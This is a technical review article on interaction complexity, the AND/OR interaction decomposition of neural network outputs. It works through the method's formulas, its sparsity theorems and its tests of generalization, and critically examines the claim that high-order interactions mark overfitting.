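# Interaction Complexity as an Account of Generalization and Training Dynamics in Neural Networks

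## Interactions, their order and the argument built on them

Interaction complexity measures how complicated the patterns are that a neural network uses on a given input. A research group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed it in a long series of papers. The method rewrites a network's output on one input, such as its score for "dog" on one photograph, as a sum of numerical effects. Each effect belongs to a set of input parts acting together, and its complexity is the number of parts in the set. The group holds that this number largely predicts which learned patterns will work on new data, and that tracking it through training shows when and why a network overfits. *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (Zhou, Ren and Zhang, 2025) discusses whether interactions could serve as a first-principles explanation of deep neural networks.

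Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the training loss, its average error on the examples it learns from. The test loss is the same average over examples kept out of training. Both usually fall at first. If the training loss keeps falling while the test loss stalls or rises, the network has begun to overfit, meaning it fits accidental features of its training examples. The usual measure of overfitting is the loss gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. Because the loss gap is a single number for a whole network and dataset, it can show that a network overfits, but not on which inputs or through which learned patterns. Interactions are meant to identify those inputs and patterns.

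### Masking

Interactions are computed from a network's outputs on masked copies of a single input. The researcher first divides the input into n input variables, such as patches of an image, words of a sentence or clusters of points in a 3D scan. Masking a variable means replacing it with a fixed baseline value that represents its absence. The output has to be expressed as one number, and for classifiers the group mostly uses the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. The notation v(T) means the output when the variables in the set T keep their real values and all the others take their baselines. If N is the set of all n variables, v(N) is the output on the intact input and v(∅) is the output when every variable is masked. There are 2^n samples in total, including these two.

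Because of that exponent, even ten variables require 1,024 runs of the network, so the papers rarely divide a whole input into variables. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) choose ten words from each prompt, excluding articles, prepositions and conjunctions in longer prompts, and leave every other word visible as a fixed background. For images, the group usually divides the feature map of an early layer into blocks and picks ten of them.

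Researchers also choose what counts as an "absent" input variable. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used zeros for image features, a special mask token for text and the average of each cluster for point clouds. Changing these baseline values changes the network's outputs on the masked samples, and therefore the interactions. An interaction thus depends on the baseline as well as on the network and the input.

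### AND interactions and OR interactions

An AND interaction is an effect that appears only when every variable in a set is present. The group's stock example is the sentence "it was raining cats and dogs outside". The words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" together push the output towards the meaning of heavy rain, and masking any one of them removes the push. The formula for a set S is

I_AND(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

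where |S| is the number of variables in S. The alternating signs strip out whatever the smaller subsets already account for. For a single variable the formula gives v({1}) − v(∅), the change from revealing that variable alone. For a pair it gives the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the same quantity in 1963 to divide the winnings of a coalition, and mathematicians know the operation as a Möbius transform.

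An OR interaction appears as soon as at least one variable in the set is present. In "the movie is disappointing and uninspiring", either adjective is enough to make the review negative, and the second adds little. The formula runs from the other end, starting with the intact input and taking variables away:

I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N∖T), again over all subsets T of S,

where N∖T is everything except T. As *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) points out, an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped.

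Either formula alone can describe the whole output, so a description that uses both needs a rule for dividing the output between them. In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) split each output into v_AND(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T) and v_OR(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T). They apply the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second, and choose the numbers γ(T) to minimize the total absolute effect, Σ|I_AND(S)| + Σ|I_OR(S)|. Lasso regression also penalizes total absolute size, because doing so tends to drive many terms to exactly zero.

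For example, suppose a network with two input variables outputs 0 with both masked, 1 with only one present, and 4 with both present. If we use only AND interactions, each variable has an effect of 1. The pair has an effect of 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, which is how much the output with both present exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

If the last output changes so that the four numbers are 0, 1, 1 and 1, the AND formula gives 1 for each variable and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the pair. These effects reproduce the outputs, but clumsily, with two gains and a penalty that cancels one of them, for a total absolute effect of 3. A single OR interaction of the pair, with effect 1, reproduces the same outputs with a total of 1. The minimization selects this interaction because no other combination has as small a total.

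The first case has more than one solution once OR interactions are allowed again. For any q between 0 and 1, we can subtract q from each single effect, give the pair an OR effect of q, and raise its AND effect to 2 + q. All four outputs are still correct, and the total absolute effect is still 4. At q = 1, the single effects are zero, and the pair has an AND effect of 3 and an OR effect of 1. The rule therefore allows any AND effect from 2 to 3 for this pair, and the value obtained depends on where the numerical optimizer stops. This matters little with two variables, but it is a reason not to read too much into the exact size of one extracted effect.

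### Order and salience

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in its set. The heavy-rain example has order 4, and a single word acting by itself has order 1. The group uses order to measure an interaction's complexity, so "simple" and "complex" patterns in these papers are always low-order and high-order interactions.

An interaction's order depends on how the researcher divides the input into variables. If "cats and dogs" enters as one phrase, the idiom "raining cats and dogs" has order 2 instead of 4. Leaving words in the background, where they are always present, has a similar effect. This follows from an identity that Li and Zhang list among the properties of AND interactions. When a variable i is always present, the effect of a set S becomes I(S) + I(S ∪ {i}), so the interaction that includes i is added to the one that doesn't. If "raining" and "and" are left in the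 background, the four-word pattern appears as a pair. An order measured on ten variables from a long prompt therefore counts only variables among those ten, with the rest of the prompt held fixed.

Most of the computed effects are tiny. The group calls an interaction salient if its absolute effect exceeds a threshold τ, and treats the rest as noise. The threshold differs between papers, so their counts of salient interactions are only roughly comparable. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) set it for language models at 5% of the largest effect on the sample. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 3% of the average change in output between a fully masked and an intact input.

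### Why universal matching proves little by itself

The papers rely heavily on a theorem they call universal matching. Under this theorem, a network's output on any masked version of an input equals the constant v(∅) plus the sum of the effects of all interactions computed from that input that remain triggered. An AND interaction remains triggered if all its variables are still present, and an OR interaction if at least one is. The equality is exact for all 2^n masked samples.

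The proof for AND interactions starts by summing I_AND(S) over all subsets S of a set T, with each effect written out by its formula. Each output v(L), for L inside T, then appears once for every set S between L and T, with a sign that alternates with the size of S. If L is smaller than T by m variables, these signs add up to (1 − 1)^m = 0. If L equals T, there is only one term, with sign +1, so the whole sum equals v(T).

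That argument does not depend on v coming from a neural network. Lou and colleagues write out the reconstruction for an arbitrary function on masked inputs, and it would work equally well for 1,024 random numbers. The formula converts between the 2^n outputs and the 2^n AND effects without loss, much as a change of coordinates does. If OR interactions are included, there are twice as many effects as outputs to match, and infinitely many combinations fit perfectly. The match does hold on "an exponential number of samples", as the papers often put it, but those samples are all masked copies of one input, and the method computed the effects from those same copies.

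Universal matching thus guarantees that the sum of effects fully accounts for the masked outputs, which many other explanation methods can't guarantee. It gives no evidence that a network works by combining patterns, because a function with no patterns in it would match equally well. That evidence has to come from how many effects the sum needs.

### Sparsity

The group claims that a handful of interactions account for nearly all of a network's output. This could easily have been false, because a list of random numbers cannot be reduced to a few dozen effects, and neither can some orderly functions.

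*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) reports the most recent measurements, on interactions extracted from image classifiers (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet), language models of the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families, and PointNet, a classifier for 3D point clouds. With ten variables there are 2,048 possible AND and OR effects, and the average number of salient ones per sample ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. The 100 largest effects on each sample were enough to predict the output on every masked version of it with an R² of 0.997 ± 0.002 across models, where 1 would be perfect.

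These results are strong, but part of the sparsity comes from the extraction method itself. The method searches for the sparsest description it can find, and with 2,048 effects available to match 1,024 outputs, it can always set about half of the effects to zero, whatever the function is. The fair comparison for 79 is therefore about 1,000. Ten variables have 10 sets of order 1 and 45 of order 2, so 100 effects are more than enough for any function built from single variables and pairs. An R² of 0.997 means that the masked outputs are about that simple, on these inputs and with these variables. The authors also add a constant to the shortened sum to make up for the effects they dropped. Even after allowing for all this, these networks need far fewer effects than an arbitrary function would.

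Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), a mostly Berkeley team outside the group, reached a similar conclusion in *SPEX*. They masked parts of inputs to language models and decomposed the outputs into parity functions, which depend on whether the number of masked variables in a set is odd or even. This is a Fourier transform for on/off variables. They too found outputs that a few terms could describe, usually with fewer than five variables per term. Their algorithm scales to inputs of about 1,000 variables, so the finding does not depend on hand-picking ten words. A parity function of d variables expands into AND interactions of at most d variables, so a low-order description in parity functions is also low-order in AND interactions.

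Whether a network's description is sparse depends on the kind of terms used to describe it. A network that computes the parity of all ten variables needs one term in the Fourier description but all 1,023 non-empty sets in AND interactions, with effects that roughly double in size at each order. Ren, Gao and colleagues list parity among the cases where their interactions are not sparse, along with periodic functions, random noise in the output, and OR relations over many variables when only AND interactions are available. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that AND-OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network has learned. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up to the Berkeley method, notes that interactions show which combinations of inputs matter but not how the model computes with them.

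### The conditions for sparsity

Why should trained networks be sparse in this sense? The group has offered two theorems. Ren, Gao and colleagues proved the first from three assumptions:

- The network has no interactions above some order M.
- On average, the output rises as more variables are revealed.
- The average output does not collapse under masking. With m′ variables revealed instead of m, it keeps at least a fraction (m′/m)^p of its value, for some constant p.

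From these they derived a ceiling on the number of salient interactions that grows roughly as a power of n, while the number of possible interactions grows as 2^n. They tested the argument on 1,000 sentences with three language models. The average output rose steadily for 84.52% to 89.87% of the sentences, depending on the model, and p lay between about 0.9 and 1.5. The models had about 29 to 51 salient interactions per sentence on average, compared with calculated ceilings of 184 to 293 and 1,024 possible interactions. Sentences that broke the second assumption also had few salient interactions, averaging 43 to 80, so sparsity evidently does not depend on that assumption, even though the proof uses it.

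The reported power of n differs between two papers that present the theorem as the same one. Ren, Zhang and colleagues give an exponent between 1.9 and 2.2, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues give one between 0.9 and 1.2. For ten variables, the first range gives a factor of about 100 and the second a factor of about 10.

The theorem's first assumption rules out very high-order interactions, which makes the theorem an odd foundation for a wider theory about networks that do acquire high-order interactions when they overfit. Ren, Gao and colleagues defend the assumption on the ground that such interactions are overfitted patterns, which networks don't commonly learn. It had little effect in their numerical check, where they set M to 9 with ten variables and so excluded only one set. The theorem also covers only AND interactions. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), another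 study of AND and OR interactions, acknowledged that nobody had proved sparsity for the two used together. It did report sparsity in practice, with about 21.8 salient interactions per image on a simple network that classifies handwritten digits.

The 2026 theorem drops the earlier assumption that there are no high-order interactions and treats both kinds of interaction at once. It uses the average output over all masked samples with exactly k variables present, for k from 0 to n. The first condition, monotonicity, is that this average rises with k. The second, smoothness, is that the change in the average from k to k + 1 differs from the next change by at most C/n, for a constant C, so the average cannot jump suddenly when one more variable appears.

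The curve limits the interactions because averaging erases everything about them except their order. An AND interaction of order j is triggered in a fixed fraction of the samples with k variables present, whichever j variables it contains. The curve therefore depends only on the sum of AND effects and the sum of OR effects at each order. Let M now stand for the smallest total absolute size of those sums that reproduces the curve to within a tolerance ε. The ceiling on the number of effects larger than ε is

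U = M / (η·ε).

The factor η, between 0 and 1, corrects for cancellation. Effects of +3 and −3 at the same order sum to zero, so neither shows in the curve. The factor is the share of the total absolute effect that remains after this summing.

The result is partly a theorem and partly a measurement, because Zhang and colleagues measured η rather than deriving it. They found an average of 0.376 on language models and 0.247 on image classifiers, with values above 0.1 for 96.6% and 86.9% of samples respectively. They also estimated M rather than proving a single number, by drawing 10,000 random curves that satisfy the two conditions and reporting the value of M that 95% of them stay below. The theorem is weak when interactions cancel one another, because the upper bound rises without limit as η approaches zero. Lou and colleagues report that such cancellation often arises when a network overfits.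 The theorem is therefore least informative about the stage of training that the wider theory is most meant to explain, and the evidence for sparsity at that stage comes from the measured counts.

### What noise looks like

Neither theorem applies to a network before training. Its parameters are random, so there is no reason to expect its output to rise as more of a picture is shown. Its interactions still matter because the account of training starts from them.

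The group summarizes a network by its distribution over orders, the total strength of its interactions at order 1, order 2 and so on up to n. Zhang, Lin and colleagues model the untrained case by supposing that every effect is a random draw from the same Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They add up positive and negative effects separately. The expected contribution of one effect to the positive total is the mean of its positive part:

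∫₀^∞ z · (1/(σ√(2π))) · e^(−z²/(2σ²)) dz = σ² / (σ√(2π)) = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

The expected positive total at order k is this constant times "n choose k", the number of sets with k members. With ten variables there are 10 sets of order 1 and 252 of order 5. Equal random effects are therefore concentrated at the middle orders, in what the papers call a spindle or fusiform shape, without any structure in the network causing it. Orders 4 to 6 hold about two thirds of the total.

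The theorem in the 2024 paper gives the constant as √(σ/2π), which can't be right. Doubling every output doubles every effect and therefore the total, but the printed expression grows only by a factor of about 1.4. The error first appears one line earlier in the proof, which gives the mean absolute value of a Gaussian as √(2σ/π) instead of σ√(2/π). The two versions agree when σ = 1, and the error doesn't change the shape across orders for any σ, because the constant multiplies every order equally.

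The assumption of equal effects matters more than the misprint. An AND effect of order k is a signed sum of 2^k outputs. If each output has independent noise of variance σ², the effect has variance 2^k·σ², as Ren, Zhang and colleagues prove in a lemma. High-order effects are then noisier than low-order ones, and the hump moves to a higher order. The table gives the expected positive total at each order under both assumptions, for n = 10 and σ = 1, counting only AND interactions.

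| Order | Number of sets | Equal noise on effects | Equal noise on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 45 | 18.0 | 35.9 |
| 3 | 120 | 47.9 | 135.4 |
| 4 | 210 | 83.8 | 335.1 |
| 5 | 252 | 100.5 | 568.7 |
| 6 | 210 | 83.8 | 670.2 |
| 7 | 120 | 47.9 | 541.6 |
| 8 | 45 | 18.0 | 287.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.0 | 90.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 12.8 |

The peak is at order 5 in one case and order 6 in the other. Real untrained networks need not match either column exactly, because two masked samples that differ in one patch usually give similar outputs, so their noise is far from independent. Still, noise should produce a hump at medium orders, and the group's untrained networks show one. Kang and colleagues encountered the same amplification in practice. They chose the Fourier description because an earlier algorithm based on AND interactions had failed when small errors in the outputs grew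 into large errors in the effects.

The counts also affect how to read any plot of strength against order. If orders 1 and 5 have equal totals, the average effect at order 5 is about 25 times smaller. A decay shape, in which the distribution is largest at order 1 and falls from there, is very different from what noise would produce.

### The argument in four premises

The group's central conclusion is that the growth of high-order interactions during training marks when a network starts to overfit and explains why. The argument has four premises.

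1. A network's output on an input is, to a good approximation, the sum of a small number of interactions.
2. Each of those interactions can be said to generalize or not, depending on whether it also turns up beyond the training data, for instance on test samples or in a second network.
3. Interactions of higher order generalize worse.
4. Training changes the distribution over orders in a regular way: it first strips out medium and high orders, then brings in interactions of gradually increasing order.

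The first premise has the best support so far, more from measurement than from proof. The second is partly a matter of definition, and the argument depends on it more than its modest wording suggests. It treats generalization as a property of one term in a sum, whereas generalization is ordinarily a property of a whole network's errors on new data. The third and fourth are empirical claims, and the fourth bears on overfitting only if the third holds. Otherwise, it only describes how a network's interactions change in training. Even if all four premises hold, a network that gains many harmful interactions need not make more mistakes on the test set, because those interactions could cancel one another or be too weak to change a prediction.

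## What it means for one interaction to generalize

Zhang's group has used three tests for whether an interaction generalizes. They check whether it also appears among the same network's interactions on test samples, in a second network trained on the test data, or in a different model given the same input. An interaction can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Similar averages on training and test samples

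Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, compared training and test samples within one network. For every set of m variables, they averaged the AND effect over the training samples of one category, such as pictures of the digit 3. They did the same for the test samples, which gave two lists of averages for each order. They then split each list into positive and negative parts, so that no entry is below zero, and took the Jaccard similarity of the resulting lists a and b:

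sim(a, b) = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ).

Identical lists score 1, and lists with no overlap score 0. Suppose two interactions average 2.0 and 1.0 on training samples and 1.8 and 0.9 on test samples. Adding the smaller of each interaction's two averages gives 2.7, and adding the larger gives 3.0, so the score is 2.7/3.0 = 0.9. The split into positive and negative parts matters when an effect changes sign. If an interaction averages +0.3 in training and −0.2 in testing, the split gives (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2), which don't overlap, so the score is 0.

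The score is calculated for a whole order, not for each interaction. If the three interactions above made up one order, it would score 2.7/3.5, or about 0.77, which wouldn't reveal that one of them had reversed. The formula uses an interaction's average effect, although Zhou and colleagues explain the idea by how often an interaction appears. An interaction worth +1 on half the samples and −1 on the other half averages zero, so it isn't counted. Confidence also affects the score. If an overfitted network's effects are all twice as large on training samples as on test samples, the score is 0.5, even though the patterns are the same.

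Noisy estimates also lower the score, and high-order effects are the noisiest. Suppose every interaction has a true average effect of exactly 1 on training and test samples alike, and the noise in each average has a standard deviation of 0.25 at order 1, with its variance doubling at each further order. The scores would then be roughly these:

| Order | Noise relative to the true effect | Jaccard score |
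|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.23 |

Every pattern in this example generalizes perfectly, yet the score falls by more than two thirds. Two lists of pure noise would score about 0.17. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise, but the noise still grows with order. One control would be to compare two random groups of training samples, each as large as the test group. If those groups score 0.35 against each other at order 5, a score of 0.35 between training and test samples is no evidence of poor generalization. Zhou and colleagues think high-order interactions generalize poorly partly because they are sensitive to noise, but we can't tell from the score alone whether these interactions generalize poorly or are just measured noisily.

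Averaging across samples also assumes that variable 3 means the same thing in every sample. This is true of census records, where variable 3 is always the same column, and roughly true of pictures of centred digits. It is not true of sentences, because the third word can play a different role in each one, so an average over sentences would mix unrelated patterns. Zhou and colleagues applied the measure to two tabular datasets and to handwritten digits, where this problem is mild.

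Researchers can also fix the meaning of the variables by hand. In the August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues marked nine parts of the face, such as the nose and the left eye, on 50 photographs of people wearing glasses. Nine variables allow about 1,000 possible AND and OR interactions. A list of the 100 that were most often salient included 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average photograph, and a similar list for 3D point clouds of motorbikes included 68.7%. A random list would include about a tenth. The experiment did not separate training samples from test samples, so it shows that interactions recur within a category, but not that they carry over to new data.

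### A reference model trained on the test data

To decide whether an interaction generalizes, the group trains a second network, the reference model, on the test data. It has the same architecture as the target network. Both networks then process the same input. An interaction of the target network counts as generalizable if it is also salient in the reference model, with the same sign. Because the networks share the input, each input variable is the same in both.

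In the August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues applied this test to two VGG-16 image classifiers. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 categories, into two equal halves. They trained the target network on one half and the reference model on the other, which served as the test set. They then divided the total strength of the matched effects by the total strength of all salient effects, and got 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones.

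Splitting the data into equal halves works better than using an ordinary test set, which is usually much smaller than the training set. A reference model trained on little data would miss the rarer patterns, so some interactions in the target network that do generalize would be counted as failing to.

The equal halves do not solve another problem, which is that the reference model was fitted to the test samples but not to the training samples. On a test sample, its interactions reflect the correct label it learned in training, so matching tends to keep the target network's effects that favor the correct answer. On a training sample, the reference model has not learned the label, and if it misclassifies the image, even a sound interaction in the target network may have no match.

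Any comparison between the two kinds of sample therefore favours the test samples. This matters most for experiments that delete the unmatched interactions and then compare training and test losses, because the choice of which interactions to keep uses information about the test labels. A reference model trained on a third, independent sample would be a fairer control. It would have been trained on neither set, so any remaining difference between them would come from the target network. Using inputs that neither network was trained on would also treat the two networks equally, but the paper's methods section describes the matching for "an input sample" without specifying which set it came from.

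Even with a fair control, a match shows only that a pattern recurs in data collected in the same way. If the cows in a dataset usually stand on grass, networks trained on either half can learn the same shortcut of identifying cows by the grass.

### Agreement between different models

People outside the companies that build language models usually can't tell whether a given sentence was in the training data, so for these models the group compares two models on the same prompt instead of separating training data from test data. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* introduced this criterion and counted an interaction as generalizable if it was salient in every model compared. Later papers also require the interaction to have the same sign in each model. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026)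 uses a reference model with a different architecture to judge the interactions of language models during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task.

A pattern that two models share is less likely to be an accident of one model's training, but it can still be wrong. Lou and colleagues explain the word or word fragment with the lowest total rank across the two models' predictions. Both models therefore rate it as likely, whether or not it is right. If two models both complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", an interaction between "capital" and "Australia" that supports the error could appear in both and would then count as generalizable.

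Models trained on overlapping web text will share some of its mistakes, and some models are more closely related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, one of the models compared, builds on a Llama model, as its name indicates. But Lou and colleagues also found high agreement between model families, so shared lineage can't be the whole explanation.

The criterion can also be too strict. If only the stronger of two models has learned a correct pattern, the criterion cannot distinguish it from an accidental one. A fine-tuned model's new specialist knowledge would therefore fail the test unless the reference model had learned it too.

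The measured agreement between models depends on how it is counted. Lou and colleagues found 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction, against 58 to 78 that only one model had. Yet between the more advanced models, they attribute 61% to 77% of the prediction score to the shared interactions. Their measure sums the shared and unshared effects separately, letting positive and negative effects cancel, and then compares the absolute values of the two sums. For example, with one shared effect of +3 and two unshared effects of +5 and −4, the measure gives 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, although the shared effect is only 3/(3 + 5 + 4), or 25%, of the total strength. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues divide by total strength, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Lou and colleagues. The 75% fairly describes the output on the intact prompt, but the unshared effects may stop cancelling once some words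 are masked.

### Chance matches and failed matches

Under both ways of comparing models, interactions can match by chance, and this is much more likely at order 1 than at the middle orders, which have many more possible sets. Suppose each of two models has eight salient AND interactions among ten variables at a given order, on random sets and with random signs. At order 1, an interaction in one model would have a match in the other 40% of the time (8/10 for the set times 1/2 for the sign). At order 5, where there are 252 possible sets, it would have a match only 1.6% of the time. The share of generalizable effects isn't corrected for chance matches, so it could be much higher at order 1 than at order 5 even between unrelated models.

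The extraction method can also cause failed matches, because its split between AND and OR interactions is often not unique. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* reports a test of this on BERT, an early language model. Two extractions from the same model on the same sentence, with different starting values for the optimizer, each gave 100 interactions, and the two sets overlapped by only 21%. A match rate of 40% between two networks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the match rate between repeated extractions from one network.

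The 2024 paper addresses this by extracting interactions from all the models jointly. The usual penalty adds up every absolute effect in every model. The main part of the joint penalty adds up only the largest absolute effect that any model has for each set. If two models each have one effect of 1, this part is 2 when the effects fall on different sets and 1 when they fall on the same set. Minimizing the penalty therefore favours descriptions that overlap.

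This removes arbitrary differences, but the search itself now produces some of the agreement. The amount it can produce is limited because the effects must still reproduce each model's outputs. A useful control would be to run the same search on two networks that should share little, such as one trained on correct labels and another on random labels.

The group has acknowledged a dilemma over how many reference models to use. A single reference model may not learn every pattern in its data, which is a reason to train several, but it is then unclear whether a match with just one is enough. The 2024 paper requires a match in all the models, and the group has also tried accepting a match in any one of them.

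Both rules get worse as the number of reference models grows. If each model independently has an 80% chance of containing a sound pattern, five models will all contain it only 33% of the time. If an accidental pattern has a 5% chance of matching each model, it will match at least one of five 23% of the time, and at least one of ten 40% of the time. Reporting the fraction of reference models that share an interaction would avoid choosing between the rules, though generalizability would then be a matter of degree.

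### Recurrence, order and usefulness

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, restate the Jaccard measure to cover both AND and OR interactions. They then take a different approach, hypothesizing that generalizable interactions have a decay-shaped distribution over orders and non-generalizable ones have a spindle-shaped distribution. They use these shapes to separate a network's interactions into two groups. Researchers can test this hypothesis with any of the matching criteria. But if they used it to define which interactions generalize, the wider argument would be circular, because the claim that high-order interactions generalize worse would follow from how they had sorted the interactions.

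None of these criteria measures whether an interaction improves predictions. In the August 2026 experiment, the output was the log odds of the correct class, so negative effects lowered the network's confidence in the right answer. Nearly a third of the strength of these negative effects counted as generalizable, and a second network trained on different images shared those generalizable effects.

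## Do high-order interactions generalize worse?

In the group's experiments, interactions that join more variables are consistently less likely to reappear in test samples or in a second network. It is unclear how much of this decline is a real failure to generalize and how much comes from the measurement, and whether the decline would appear on any task or only on the kinds of data the group has used.

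### Training and test samples, order by order

Zhou and colleagues reported the first results broken down by interaction order. They trained seven-layer networks on census records and television news data, and three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20) on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Average interaction effects on training and test samples were usually more similar at low orders than at high ones, as measured by the Jaccard score.

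Zhang, Lin and colleagues extended the test to images. They trained LeNet, a small early classifier, on MNIST, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, and VGG-13 on both CUB-200, which has photographs of 200 bird species, and Tiny-ImageNet. In all four cases the score, averaged over ten categories, kept falling as order rose. Cheng and colleagues found the same fall on these datasets, with AlexNet among the networks. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported it for four networks, including BERT-Tiny, a small language model trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

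The fall therefore holds across about a dozen pairs of network and dataset. It is harder to interpret, because the averages mix unrelated patterns wherever a variable has no fixed meaning. This problem is most severe for the film reviews, where the variables are ten words drawn at random from each sentence. Averaged over enough sentences, every set of three words should have about the same effect, so the training and test lists will differ mainly by sampling noise.

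In that situation the score depends on how large the average effect at an order is compared with the noise. Single words tend to push a well-trained network towards the right answer, so their average effect is well above zero. Effects that join many words are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so their average is close to zero. The score would then fall with order even if every interaction in every sentence reflected a sound pattern. With 50 samples, which the paper gives as its typical number, an effect with a standard deviation of 1 across samples leaves noise of about 0.14 in the average, nearly three times the size of a true average of 0.05.

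Zhou and colleagues also ran a test that avoids averaging. They took the salient interactions on a sample, added an adversarial perturbation (a small change computed to mislead the network), and counted how many of the interactions' effects changed sign. The share that changed sign rose with order in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two trained on tabular data. In this test, a set of variables means the same thing before and after the perturbation. But the test measures whether effects keep their sign under attack, not whether they recur in new images, and effects that are noisier to begin with will change sign more often.

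### Images with wrong labels

A network can learn a wrong label for a training image only by memorizing something about that image, since no general pattern supports the label. If memorization relies on high-order interactions, that is separate evidence that they generalize worse. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels wrong. Networks trained with more wrong labels had stronger high-order effects.

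Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared images within each network, rather than comparing whole networks as that experiment did. The networks used interactions of much higher order for 100 images that the researchers had mislabelled than for 100 original images.

The paper reports that 0.17% of the images were mislabelled, but the procedure in its appendix gives a larger share. The researchers relabelled 100 images in each category, or 1,000 images in a ten-category dataset. That is about 1.7% of the 60,000 training images in MNIST and 2% of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The reported figure matches 100 images out of 60,000, so the researchers may have counted only one category. The discrepancy doesn't affect the direction of the result.

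How they chose the images matters more. They took the images on which a trained network had the lowest confidence and relabelled each with its second most likely category. These images were already unusual, and might have involved high-order interactions even with their correct labels. Comparing the same low-confidence images with right and wrong labels would settle this. Zhou and colleagues describe their wrong labels as random, so this objection applies less to their result.

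The AND formula gives a reason to expect memorization at high orders. Suppose an image has ten patches, and memorizing it raises the network's output by c on the intact image but on none of its masked copies. Then the order-10 effect rises by c and no other effect changes. If the rise carries over to copies with one or two patches masked, the changes are these, counting only AND interactions:

| Where the output rises by c | Order 8 | Order 9 | Order 10 | Sum | Total absolute size |
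|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact image only | none | none | +c | c | c |
| Also with one patch masked | none | 10 effects of +c | −9c | c | 19c |
| Also with two patches masked | 45 effects of +c | 10 effects of −8c | +36c | c | 161c |

In the last row, effects with a total absolute size of 161c add up to a change of just c. The formula produces large effects that cancel when a response is confined to nearly complete copies of an image. This fits the proposal by Zhang, Lin and colleagues that cancellation, along with high order, is a sign of poor generalization on a sample. But the effects show only that the response disappears when patches are missing, which is true of memorized images and also of any correct rule that needs most of the input. Extracting OR interactions as well may give a shorter description than the one in the table.

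### Matches in a reference model

The reference-model test compares two networks on the same image, so it doesn't depend on averages across images. In the August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues applied it to each order of interaction in their VGG-16 networks after 256 passes through the training data. More than 70% of the strength of the target network's order-1 interactions had a match in the reference model, compared with 32.75% at order 6.

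He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had already run this kind of test on image classifiers and on language models, including BERT, Qwen3 and Llama. They judged that the earlier claim rested on "two experiments that lack sufficient rigor". This was partly self-criticism, since Junpeng Zhang and Quanshi Zhang co-wrote both this report and the 2024 paper with the mislabelled images. With this test they still found that matches became rarer as order rose, but they saw "no clear boundary" between interactions that generalize and those that don't. They concede that the link with order has only empirical support.

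Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of language models trained by different organizations and found that interactions of orders 1 and 2 were the most widely shared. They drew no strong conclusion about orders 8 to 10 because there were so few interactions of those orders. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* also reported more overlap between networks at low orders.

Chance matches are especially likely at order 1, so the figure for that order needs a correction. Most single patches of a recognizable object should raise the score of the right class, so their signs will often agree whatever the networks have learned. Researchers could estimate the chance rate by matching the target network's interactions on one image against the reference model's interactions on a different image. As an illustration, we can take chance rates of 40% at order 1 and 2% at order 6, close to those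 in the earlier example with eight salient interactions. Rescaling each share as (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) gives 50% and 31%, so the gap would shrink from about 37 points to 19.

By the same reasoning, the 32.75% is more impressive, because there are 210 sets of order 6 and two unrelated networks would rarely agree on one. If signs were random, about 138 of the 210 sets would have to be salient in the reference model to produce that share by chance. The networks for which the paper reports counts had at most 79.1 salient interactions on average, across all orders and both kinds. A good part of the high-order strength must therefore come from something that training reproduces on different images, so it would be wrong to treat high-order interactions in general as noise.

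The overall share is higher for positive effects (42.7%) than for negative effects (31.6%), possibly because training pushes both networks to raise the score of the correct label, which favors agreement on positive effects. Negative effects may also lie at higher orders on average, in which case part of the gap would come from the difference in order. Comparing positive and negative effects within each order would separate these causes.

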